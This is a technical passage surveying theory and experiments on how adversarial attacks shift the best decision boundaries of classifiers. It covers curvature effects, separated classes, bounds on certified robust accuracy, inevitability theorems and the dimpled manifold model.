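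The best boundary points in these examples were also often within ε of the Bayes boundary. Frank proved that this happens when the data are spread evenly over an interval or when the classes do not overlap. But in the example with two normal distributions, the left boundary point moves by 2.6ε, so it does not always happen.

### Curved boundaries

In two or more dimensions, moving a boundary can also change its length or area. Let n be the direction pointing straight out of the class 1 region at a boundary point, and let κ be the sum of the boundary's curvatures there, which is positive where the region bulges outwards. For a circle, κ is one divided by the radius. Pushing a small piece of boundary outwards by δ changes the density on it by δ times the slope of ρ in direction n, and multiplies its area by 1 + κδ. The density-weighted area of the piece therefore changes, per unit of area,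 by

δ × (slope of ρ along n + ρκ).

The accuracy cost is again ½Dδ² per unit of area, where D is now the slope of w₀ρ₀ − w₁ρ₁ along n. Balancing the cost against ε times the change in density-weighted area gives García Trillos and Murray's formula for the outward speed of the boundary under an ℓ2 attack:

v = −(slope of ρ along n + ρκ) / D.

The first term moves the boundary towards sparser data. The second pulls bulges inwards, which shortens the boundary. To first order in ε, the boundary thus moves exactly as if the classifier minimised

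R(f) + ε × density-weighted boundary area.

A stronger attacker has the same effect as a heavier penalty on boundary area. For larger ε the equivalence is only approximate.

García Trillos and Murray isolate the curvature term with data spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The share of class 0 rises steadily from zero at the centre to one at the rim, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 inside a circle of radius ½. The circle shrinks as ε grows, even though the density is uniform. Its radius initially changes at a rate of −1 per unit of ε, and by ε = 0.05 the best radius is 0.437. In d dimensions, the initial rate is −(d − 1), because a sphere curves in d − 1 directions.

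The best circle shrinks to a radius of about 0.35 as ε grows to about 0.089. Beyond that point, predicting class 0 everywhere has a lower robust risk than any circle around the centre, so the best boundary disappears. The speed formula cannot predict this sudden disappearance.

In a second example, each class consists of two round clusters in the plane, arranged so that the Bayes boundary is S-shaped. García Trillos and Murray found numerically that the S straightened as ε grew. The result was nearly the same as under mean curvature flow, which moves each boundary point at a speed proportional to the curvature there. The density had only a modest slope, so curvature accounted for most of the movement.

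### Choosing among equally accurate boundaries

A problem can have many Bayes classifiers. Suppose wheat is more common at measurements below 0, rye is more common above 1, and the two are equally common at every value in between. Any threshold from 0 to 1 achieves the lowest possible standard risk. With an attacker, the thresholds' risks differ because some have more data near them than others.

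Bungert and Stinson applied their convergence theorem for the nonlocal perimeter to this case and showed that, under some further conditions, the robust-optimal classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier with the smallest density-weighted boundary area. In the wheat and rye example, that classifier puts its threshold where the density is lowest between 0 and 1. The low-density claim is exactly right here because every threshold in this range is equally accurate.

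### How far apart the two boundaries can be

The speed formula assumes that the robust-optimal boundary is smooth, which nobody has proved in general. Morris and colleagues' bounds from the previous section don't require this assumption. They are of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and of order √ε if it has corners.

Morris and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow when both boundaries are smooth. It starts from the point of the robust-optimal boundary that lies farthest outside the Bayes classifier's class 1 region. The boundary cannot curve sharply outwards there, because a neighbouring point would then lie even farther away. The balance condition then implies that the two weighted densities at this point differ by at most order ε. The theorem assumes that this difference grows steadily with distance from the Bayes boundary, so the point must lie within order ε of that boundary.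 For boundaries that may not be smooth, they show instead that cutting a ball out of a region that extends too far would lower the robust risk.

The best boundary can move further at corners, because rounding a corner shortens the boundary considerably with very little loss of accuracy. Morris and colleagues estimate the effect for a class region shaped like a right-angled wedge. Replacing the tip with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r, or about 0.43r. The area that changes label is proportional to r², and the class densities there differ by an amount proportional to r, so the accuracy loss is proportional to r³. Balancing a robustness gain of order εr against this loss gives a best radius of order √ε. With the densities in their example and ε = 0.01, the best arc has a radius of about 0.27 and pulls the tip back by about 0.11, eleven times the attack radius.

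Morris and Murray had earlier bounded the distance by order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.9985, so the bound was almost useless for images. The exponents in the new bounds do not depend on d, although the constant for smooth boundaries still grows in proportion to d.

Morris and colleagues also cover classifiers that minimise the robust risk on a finite training set, but for smooth boundaries in d > 2 dimensions, their result requires somewhat more than ε^(−2d) training examples. With ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, that is more than 10²⁰.

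### The worst case over many distributions

The bounds of Morris and colleagues concern one fixed distribution as ε shrinks. Zhang, Peng and Yang ask how large the excess robust risk must be for the hardest distribution in a family, which can differ at each ε. Two numbers describe the family. The smoothness β limits how quickly the class shares can change between nearby points. The margin exponent α limits how many inputs lie where the classes are almost evenly mixed. The fraction of inputs where the class shares are within t of one half is at most of order t^α.

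When αβ is below 1 and the smoothness is the same in every direction, the best attainable excess robust risk from n examples in d dimensions is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the usual error from learning with limited data. The second remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. With β = 1 and α = ½ it equals ε^(3/4), which is about 0.032 at ε = 0.01. This is larger than ε because the hardest distributions contain more and more narrow islands as ε shrinks, and each island adds error whether the classifier keeps or erases it. When αβ exceeds 1, the second term is of order ε, as it is for a single distribution with a smooth boundary.

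If smoothness differs between directions, the first term depends on an average over all directions, but the second depends only on the least smooth one. Greater smoothness in the other directions makes the classifier easier to learn but doesn't reduce the order of the attack's effect.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also calculated how the cost of the attack changes with a limit on excess standard risk. For β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.01, with ample data and ignoring constants, the results are:

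| Permitted excess standard risk | Contribution of the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points or less | 10 points |
| 1 point | 4.6 points |
| 3.2 points or more | 3.2 points |

Very strict limits on excess standard risk all cause the same large loss of robustness, because the classifier has to follow nearly every island. Raising the limit above 3.2 points does not lower the order of magnitude of that loss any further. For the hardest distributions, accuracy can therefore be traded for robustness only within a limited range.

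The same analysis leads to a practical classifier that divides the input space into cells, fits a simple polynomial in each, and chooses the cell size with the lowest error under attack on held-out examples. Stronger attackers call for larger cells, with a width of order √ε when β = 1 and data are plentiful. Zhang, Peng and Yang tested the method on 569 breast tumours described by three measurements, which they first converted to ranks. Over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08, its average test error was 6.4 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for a neural network with adversarial training.

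### When the best boundary stays in dense data

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) derived the best classifier under an ℓ2 attack for two normal classes, of equal or unequal size, with the same variance in every direction. Their results show that the best boundary does not always move towards sparser data.

Place the class means at −μ and +μ with variance 1, and let ε be smaller than μ. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the attack in effect moves each class mean towards the other by ε, so the best threshold is that of ordinary classification with means at ±(μ − ε):

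ln(share of the class at −μ / share of the class at +μ) / (2(μ − ε)).

No other classifier does better, however complicated its regions. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when they expand by ε in every direction.

If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold stays at 0 for every ε below μ. With means at ±0.5, the two bell curves merge into a single hump, so this threshold sits at the densest point in the data. The density is flat there, so moving the threshold a small distance δ reduces the risk added by the attack only by an amount of order εδ². The same move raises the standard risk by a larger amount, of order δ². A threshold at 1 lies in sparser data, and an attack with ε = 0.1 adds only 2.4 points to its risk, compared with 3.6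 points at 0. But its standard risk is 37.9 per cent instead of 30.9, so its robust risk is still higher, at 40.3 per cent instead of 34.5.

When one class is more common than the other, the threshold moves. Suppose 80 per cent of the inputs belong to a class with mean −1 and 20 per cent to a class with mean +1. The Bayes threshold is 0.69, and its standard risk is 11.2 per cent.

| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
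|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Robust risk of the Bayes threshold | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Robust risk of the best threshold | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| Standard risk of the best threshold | 11.8% | 13.7% |

At ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier has a higher risk under attack than the 20 per cent risk of always predicting the larger class. The best threshold moves toward lower ρ, but also further into the smaller class. Without any attack, the classifier mislabels 38 per cent of the smaller class at the Bayes threshold and 50 per cent at the best threshold for ε = 0.3, while the share of the larger class it mislabels falls from 4.5 to 2.3 per cent. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier of these data, some threshold on the line through the two means does at least as well on both standard and robust risk. More data or a more flexible model therefore cannot remove the conflict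 between the two risks.

With three classes, the best classifier can change abruptly as the attack grows stronger. Dobriban and colleagues consider normal classes in a row, with 35 per cent of the data in each outer class and 30 per cent in the middle one. If the means are −1, 0 and 1, the Bayes classifier has boundary points at ±0.35 and an accuracy of 60.2 per cent, which an attack with ε = 0.3 reduces to 45.8 per cent. A classifier that never predicts the middle class, with its only boundary point at 0, achieves 58.9 per cent without the attack and 53.1 per cent with it. Its boundary point is at the peak of the density, where ρ is 0.289, compared with 0.282 at each Bayes boundary point. But it has one boundary point instead of two, so its density-weighted boundary area is about half as large.

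## When an empty gap separates the classes

When classes meet or overlap, a more robust boundary is usually somewhat less accurate. If an empty gap separates them, every boundary that stays inside the gap is Bayes-optimal, so choosing the most robust of these boundaries doesn't reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with wheat measurements from 0 to 1 and rye measurements from 2 to 3, a threshold at 1.5 withstood an attack that succeeded against one at 1.01.

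### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart in the attacker's norm. They prove that r-separated classes always have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and also robust at radius r. The proof constructs one. For each class i, define the score

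fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r,

and give x the label with the lowest score.

- Moving an input by a distance t changes its distance to any set of points by at most t, so each score changes by at most t/r. A function with such a limit on its rate of change is Lipschitz, here with constant 1/r.
- Before the attack, an input of class y has a score of 0 for its own class. Its score for every other class is at least 2, because the other classes are at least 2r away.
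- A change smaller than r leaves the score for class y below 1 and every other score above 1, so the label stays the same. (At exactly r, two scores can tie.)

In the wheat and rye example, r is 0.5. A wheat seed at 0.9 scores 0 for wheat and 2.2 for rye. If an attacker moves it to 1.35, the scores become 0.7 and 1.3, and the label is still "wheat".

This classifier's boundary runs through the middle of the gap, where the two nearest classes are equally far away. Other scores would also work if, at every input, the correct class's score is at least 2 higher than any other and no score changes faster than 1/r nearby. A robust classifier's boundary can therefore wind through the gap between intricately shaped classes, as long as the scores change slowly around the data.

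### How far apart are real image classes?

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of the ImageNet photographs. They computed the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images with different labels, both within the training set and between test and training images. The last column compares the training-set distance with 2ε, the minimum separation required for robustness at radius ε.

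| Dataset | Usual ε | Training to training | Test to training | Distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. The ImageNet subset had three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

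Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the conflict between robustness and accuracy in image classification, and that the conflict is "not intrinsic." They point out that the classes are not r-separated in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where every accurate classifier is fragile. The example's first feature sometimes disagrees with the label, and its normally distributed features can take any value, so the classes overlap.

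Their own training experiments fit this view. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93 per cent of the training images under attack, but only 43.5 per cent of the test images. The network had thus found a boundary that was robust around the images it had seen but did not generalize well to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference. For networks trained with the TRADES loss, the difference shrank from 43 to 26 points, and robust test accuracy rose from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent.

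### Estimates of a ceiling on robust accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reach the opposite conclusion. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within ε. Zhang and Sun calculate an upper bound on this share from the data alone.

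They estimate any unknown class densities from the examples, much as Pavlidis and colleagues did. They then spread each input's label evenly over all points within ε, which blurs the densities. They prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error, the lowest possible standard risk. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents, blurring with ε = 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent. On Chan, an artificial dataset whose densities change more sharply, it rose from 5.4 to 9.7 per cent.

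In the last step, Zhang and Sun count every input within ε of the blurred densities' Bayes boundary as an error, add the inputs that the blurred Bayes classifier mislabels elsewhere, and subtract the total from 100 per cent to get the ceiling. For Moons the ceiling is 85.7 per cent, and a network with certified training reached 84.2 per cent. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the ceiling is 67.5 per cent. The best certified result they cite rose from 53.9 per cent in 2017 to 62.8 per cent in 2023.

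These results stay below the ceilings, but the formula does not give a strict limit. It can overstate the unavoidable error even when the densities are known exactly. In Frank's example of a rare class surrounded by a common one, with ε = 0.05, the formula gives an unavoidable error of 6.4 per cent, but the best classifier has a robust risk of 4 per cent. Blurring the densities models the attacker's changes as random, and a classifier can exploit the sharp edges of the original densities.

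In a second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun allow a classifier to mislabel a small share κ of the points around each input. They prove that the ceiling on robust accuracy rises as κ grows. The best classifier under this weaker requirement is still fully robust at the inputs that meet it, but only within a much smaller radius.

### Why the two sides disagree

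If the wheat and rye densities are known, Zhang and Sun's formula gives an upper bound of 100 per cent at ε = 0.2, which agrees with the theorem on r-separated classes. The two sides therefore differ mainly in what they infer about a distribution from a finite sample.

A density estimate can make classes overlap even when a real gap separates them. Suppose we estimate the wheat and rye densities by placing a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each measurement. The estimated classes then overlap, with a Bayes error of about 4 per cent, although no wheat seed measures more than 1 and no rye seed less than 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is almost zero. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, images lie far apart, and the estimated overlap depends heavily on how widely the estimate spreads each image.

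Distances between samples can err in the other direction by showing a gap where none exists. If 60,000 images of random noise, with the dimensions of CIFAR-10 images, were labeled by coin toss, even the closest two would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart under ℓ∞, because each image has so many values. That is over four times the separation in CIFAR-10, yet no classifier could label new images better than chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish a gap in the underlying distribution, but argue that any close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

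The sides also treat labels differently. If each image has one true label, the classes can be disjoint. Zhang and Sun object that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so a picture may show either a cat or the back of a dog. When people relabelled the CIFAR-10 test images for the CIFAR-10H dataset, they disagreed about more than a third of them. An image with two possible labels belongs to both classes, so the distance between the classes is zero. But disagreement accounts for little of the CIFAR-10 ceiling. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at 3 to 5 per cent, compared with an unavoidable error of about 32 per cent for CIFAR-10 under attack. Most of the error under attack comes from the blurring and from the estimated densities near the boundary.

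Any gap protects the data only up to half its width, so the choice of ε matters in principle. For CIFAR-10, however, it makes the disagreement sharper, because Zhang and Sun find a loss of about a third at ε = 0.008, while the measured separation would allow perfect robustness on the sampled images up to ε = 0.106.

### Finding the middle of the gap

A gap guarantees that a robust boundary exists, but the learner still has to find it. Suppose a learner has seen one wheat seed at 0.6 and one rye seed at 2.2 and places the threshold halfway between them, at 1.4. This threshold will label every future seed correctly, but an attacker with ε = 0.5 can move the 10 per cent of wheat seeds above 0.9 across it. Only a threshold at exactly 1.5 withstands this attacker, and the learner has to see seeds close to both edges of the gap to locate it.

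With many features, the learner must also find the right tilt. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, proved how much this costs for linear classifiers. They consider classes that some hyperplane separates robustly at radius r, in d dimensions, where the diameter of the data is at most a fixed multiple of the ℓ2 margin. With n training examples:

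- a support vector machine has an expected standard risk of at most order 1/n, whatever the number of dimensions;
- for every learning method, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust risk of at least order d/n.

Doubling the number of dimensions can therefore double the number of examples needed for a given robust risk, but the guarantee for standard risk stays the same. In the hard distributions, the gap is only just wide enough for robustness at radius r, so essentially one hyperplane achieves it. Many other hyperplanes separate the classes, and a learner can find one without seeing inputs near the edges of the gap.

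The dependence on d disappears if the gap is wider than the attack requires. Let γ be the ℓ2 margin left after enlarging every input to a ball of radius r, and let Δ be the diameter of the enlarged data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust risk is at most of order Δ²/(γ²n). For each training example in turn, it finds the most damaging permitted change. If the current classifier mislabels the altered input, the algorithm adds that input to the weights if its label is positive and subtracts it if its label is negative. In the example with two seeds, the threshold at 1.4 is already robust at ε = 0.3, because the gap is wide enough to tolerate an error of 0.1.

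The position of the middle also depends on the norm. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 3, the ℓ2 middle is a sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both classes. In 1,000 dimensions, according to the paper's formula, part of the ℓ∞ middle is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.09 of the inner sphere. A boundary with the best possible ℓ∞ robustness can therefore be very fragile under ℓ2.

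They also proved that adversarial training can require unrealistic amounts of data when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example, do not have this weakness, because their boundaries lie midway between examples of different classes.

Finding a robust classifier can remain impractical even with more data. Zhao describes problems in which a robust classifier exists, a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, and an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to compute. Yet no efficient algorithm in the broad family that learns only from averages over the data can find the robust classifier.

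### A different radius for each input

The gap between classes may be narrow in one place and wide in another. Suppose wheat measurements lie between 0 and 1, rye between 1.2 and 2, and a second variety of wheat between 5 and 6. A boundary midway across the first gap can protect the nearest seeds on both sides only against changes of up to 0.1, while one midway across the second can protect them against changes of up to 1.5. An attack radius of 0.5 therefore makes errors unavoidable around the first gap, and a radius of 0.1 is far smaller than the second gap allows.

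*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) defines a classifier that maximises robust accuracy at one fixed radius r, and proposes approximating it by deleting training examples until the remaining classes are r-separated. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) propose dropping the fixed radius. Their classifier keeps the Bayes label wherever there are data and gives every other point the label of the nearest point with data. In the example, this puts thresholds at 1.1 and 3.5.

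Around each input x, they define a region containing all points closer to x than to any point where the Bayes classifier prefers the other class or is indifferent. Their classifier matches the Bayes classifier's accuracy and gives the same label throughout each region, which makes it robust there. They prove that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input. For instance, a threshold at 1.15 would protect the wheat below 1 better but the rye above 1.2 less.

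Learning this classifier takes somewhat more care than learning an accurate one. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the k closest training examples. For its accuracy to approach the Bayes classifier's as the number of training examples n grows, k only has to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Robustness also requires k to grow faster than log n, because an attacker can exploit any point in an input's region where the majority vote is wrong, so the vote has to be right throughout the region. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that slower growth fails even for a single evenly distributed feature.

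Their proposal adds nothing when the classes overlap. In the example with two bell curves, every point has data around it, so their classifier is the Bayes classifier, with its threshold at 0. The protected regions shrink to nothing as inputs approach that threshold.

### When proofs of inevitability apply

Several theorems seem to rule out robust classifiers in high dimensions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved one in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) for data on the unit sphere in n dimensions.

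With two or more classes, any classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to at least one of them. The rest of the sphere is then at least half of it. By a classical isoperimetric inequality, expanding such a set by ε covers at least as much as expanding a half-sphere would. The part it leaves uncovered is at most

√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. Only inputs in this part can be safe from attack. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, it is about 0.00000013 of the surface. If the class's density is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, the share of safe inputs in the class is at most V times this number. An evenly spread class therefore has almost no safe inputs, but for a class with V above eight million the theorem gives no information.

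Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a class spread evenly over all possible images, an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough to attack more than 99 per cent of inputs. By comparison, two random images with 3,072 values are typically about 22.6 apart. Their general bound is useless for small ℓ∞ attacks because it is negative at the usual radii.

Real image classes are not evenly spread, and Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robust classification requires this unevenness. If a classifier in n dimensions has a robust risk of at most δ against ℓ2 attacks of size ε, then at least one class must have a fraction of at least 1 − δ of its inputs in a set whose volume is at most of order exp(−nε). This is because the robust inputs of a class lie more than ε inside the region with its label, and in high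 dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, removing the outer tenth of a ball's radius leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume.

Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if each class also has little of its data within 2ε of the sets where the others are concentrated. This condition loosens r-separation by allowing a few exceptions. In one of their examples, the first class lies in a small cap of a sphere and becomes ever denser towards the cap's centre, while the second is spread evenly over the rest. The first class's peak density is infinite, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply. With a flat boundary at the cap's edge, 0.1 from its centre, only about 5 per cent of the data is vulnerable to an attack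 with ε = 0.01 in high dimensions, even though the classes touch.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether photographs and generated images meet these conditions. For each class in three datasets, they measured the volume of a box that holds all the images and is aligned with their main directions of variation. They added flipped, rotated and cropped copies to have enough images. They wrote the volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of values per image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and it also rose with resolution in the other two datasets. With classes this concentrated, the inevitability bound falls below zero and is therefore uninformative.

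Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 combinations of network and defence on the same images at each of four sizes. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust combination on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the required change fell about 6-fold for photographs of food, 15-fold for seeds and 23-fold for AI-generated images, which the networks had to match to one of ten generators.

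The total ℓ2 change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. But the ℓ2 distance between two images grows about 6-fold with the same increase in resolution, so the networks' boundaries moved closer to the data relative to the distances between images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure the separation between classes, which they consider generally intractable for real images. They leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the networks.

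## Where trained networks place their boundaries

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) compares a trained network's boundary with the best possible one, using realistic images generated from known densities. This is one way to separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

### Images with a known best boundary

Richardson and Weiss used handwritten digits and CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. For each task, such as telling smiling faces from others, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class. Each Gaussian resembles a thin, flat patch that extends along a few directions (ten for faces, six for digits) and has a small standard deviation σ in all the others. Together, the patches approximate a curved surface. Images drawn from the mixtures look like slightly blurred photographs. The Bayes classifier's accuracy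 was close to 100 per cent in all 15 tasks, 12 with faces and 3 with digits.

Whether the Bayes classifier is also robust depends on how the spreads of the two classes compare. Suppose all patches have the same thickness σ and the same set of spreads along their own directions. As σ shrinks to zero, the Bayes classifier picks the class with the nearest patch. The classification of almost every image then stays the same under any ℓ2 change smaller than half the shortest distance between patches of different classes. This theorem holds in any number of dimensions.

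The Bayes classifier is fragile when one class is much narrower than the other in some direction. Take two equally common Gaussian classes with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The Bayes classifier predicts the narrow class between −0.030 and 0.030, and its standard risk is only 1.3 per cent. But an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε = 0.031 can push every member of the narrow class out of that interval, which raises the risk to 52 per cent. The data are about fifty times sparser at the boundary than at the centre of the narrow class, but the two are only 0.03 apart.

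Richardson and Weiss made both kinds of dataset. In the symmetric version, σ was 0.01 for every patch. In the asymmetric version, they added one broad component with σ = 0.5 to each class. Fooling the Bayes classifier for male and female faces took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 on the symmetric data and 0.9 on the asymmetric data. On these faces, changes below about 1.5 are almost invisible and changes of about 3 are obvious.

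They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric data, where an accurate and robust boundary exists. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores an input by adding up bell curves centred on training examples. For smiling faces, the average changes needed were:

| Classifier | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| RBF support vector machine | 2.23 |
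| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

The convolutional network was accurate but fragile in all 15 tasks. Adding filters or layers did not make it more robust, and neither did training it on up to a million images. Training with the TRADES loss produced a robust network at only one setting, and that network was much less accurate than the RBF machine. Neither the data nor a shortage of examples can explain the convolutional network's fragility, because training the RBF machine on the same images produced a much more robust boundary. The linear machine is also trained for a large margin, but no flat boundary fits these classes well.

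The evidence from real images is less clear. On five tasks with real CelebA photographs, the RBF machine was again robust and the other two were fragile. It was also the most robust of the three on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but there it was on average 7 per cent less accurate than the convolutional network. Richardson and Weiss point out that real classes may be asymmetric, in which case different classifiers may trade off accuracy and robustness differently. They also measured distances using attacks, which can miss the shortest successful change, and averaged only over the attacks that succeeded.

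### Sparse regions within the attacker's reach

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, found that the boundaries of fragile networks run through sparse data. The low-density claim would explain their fragility if the boundaries ran through dense data instead. He measured density in a network's latent space, where each image is represented by the activations of one of the network's layers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, he drew a line between the centre of one class and the nearest other class centre, then projected the images of both classes onto it. The network confused the two classes mainly between the centres, where there were few images.

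He also measured the average distance from each test image to its three nearest training images in latent space. For ResNet-34, a standard image network, this distance was 3.99 for correctly classified images and 4.10 for misclassified ones. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, the distances were 1.43 and 1.57. Even these differences of 3 and 9 per cent can mean much larger differences in density, because density falls with a high power of the distance between neighbours when the data vary in many directions.

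The same networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. One attack lowered ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.3 to 1.0 per cent and ConvNeXt-Tiny's from 82.1 to 1.0 per cent. Schneider's remedy, which mixes the predictions for nearby training images into the result, raised these figures by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

The main objection to the low-density account is that the boundaries already lie in sparse regions, yet the networks are still not robust. Part of the answer is that Schneider measured density in latent space, while the attacker changes pixels. Suppose wheat seeds lie close to (−1, 0) in the input plane and rye seeds close to (1, 0), and a network's last layer computes the single number x₁ + 30x₂. In this one-dimensional latent space, the classes form tight clumps around −1 and 1, with the boundary at 0, midway across a wide gap. In the input plane, a change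 of only about 0.033, almost straight up, moves a wheat seed across the boundary. The network stretches that direction thirtyfold, so a wide gap in latent space can correspond to a tiny change in the input.

The objection would still have force if density were measured in pixels, because real images lie near a surface of few dimensions and almost all of the surrounding space is empty. A boundary can run alongside that surface at a tiny distance without meeting any data. Suppose all seeds lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with wheat between 0.1 and 0.9 and rye between 1.1 and 1.9. Two possible boundaries are the vertical line x₁ = 1 and the shallow wave

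x₂ = −0.05 sin(πx₁).

The wave passes just below the wheat and just above the rye, and it crosses the axis only in the gaps. Both boundaries classify every seed correctly and lie entirely where the density is zero.

| | Vertical line | Shallow wave |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | 0% | 0% |
| Density on the boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Susceptible mass at ε = 0.06 | 0% | 100% |

Kindermans and Staats's network had a boundary like the wave. Low density at the boundary is therefore compatible with complete fragility.

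### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training routinely produces boundaries like the wave. In their account, a fast "clinging" phase first brings the boundary very close to the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface that contains the images. The boundary then develops shallow bulges that put each training example on the correct side, in a slower "dimpling" phase.

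The proposed reason is that training moves the boundary only where the network misclassifies examples. Suppose the boundary starts above the surface, so that the network gives all the examples there the same label. Training pulls the boundary down towards the examples with the other label and does little to move it elsewhere. Where the boundary starts below the surface, training pulls it up. The network can then fit the labels with gentle bends if its confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the surface, but this steepness also lets a small perpendicular change alter the label.

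Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks with one hidden layer. The training data lay on a line in the plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions, with the two classes alternating along it. The boundary moved close to the line or sheet in the first few passes through the data, then bent gently around the examples. A boundary that cut straight through the sheet between neighbouring clusters would have been more robust, but the networks did not learn one.

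The model may also explain a puzzling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered images so that a first network mislabelled them, then trained a second network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. In Shamir and colleagues' explanation, which uses cats and guacamole as the two classes, the first network's boundary lies a distance *a* below every cat image and the same distance above every guacamole image.

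- The attack moves each cat down by 2a, to a point a below the boundary, where its new label is "guacamole". It moves each guacamole image up by 2a, where its new label is "cat".
- The second network learns a boundary that runs a above the points labelled "guacamole" and a below those labelled "cat".
- This new boundary is again a below the original cats and a above the original guacamole images, so it agrees with the first one.

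The evidence from real images is weaker. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This broadly matches the decline in average margin that Mickisch and colleagues measured. But the distance was already small before training, because even a random boundary tends to pass close to the data in high dimensions.

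To compare directions along the surface with directions away from it, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They then ran three kinds of ℓ2 attack: unrestricted, restricted to the surface, and restricted to directions off the surface. Adversarial examples on the surface were 3.6 to 6.2 times as far from the original image as unrestricted ones. Those found in directions off the surface were only 1 to 3 per cent farther than unrestricted ones.

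These ratios do not show that the boundary follows the surface. Fawzi and colleagues proved that an attacker confined to a random k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space needs a change about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted attacker needs. Because the surface has few dimensions, this factor is large even if the boundary has no relation to the surface.

| Dataset | √(n/k), expected for random directions | Length of the attack divided by the length of its part along the surface | Distance under the surface attack divided by the unrestricted distance |
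|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

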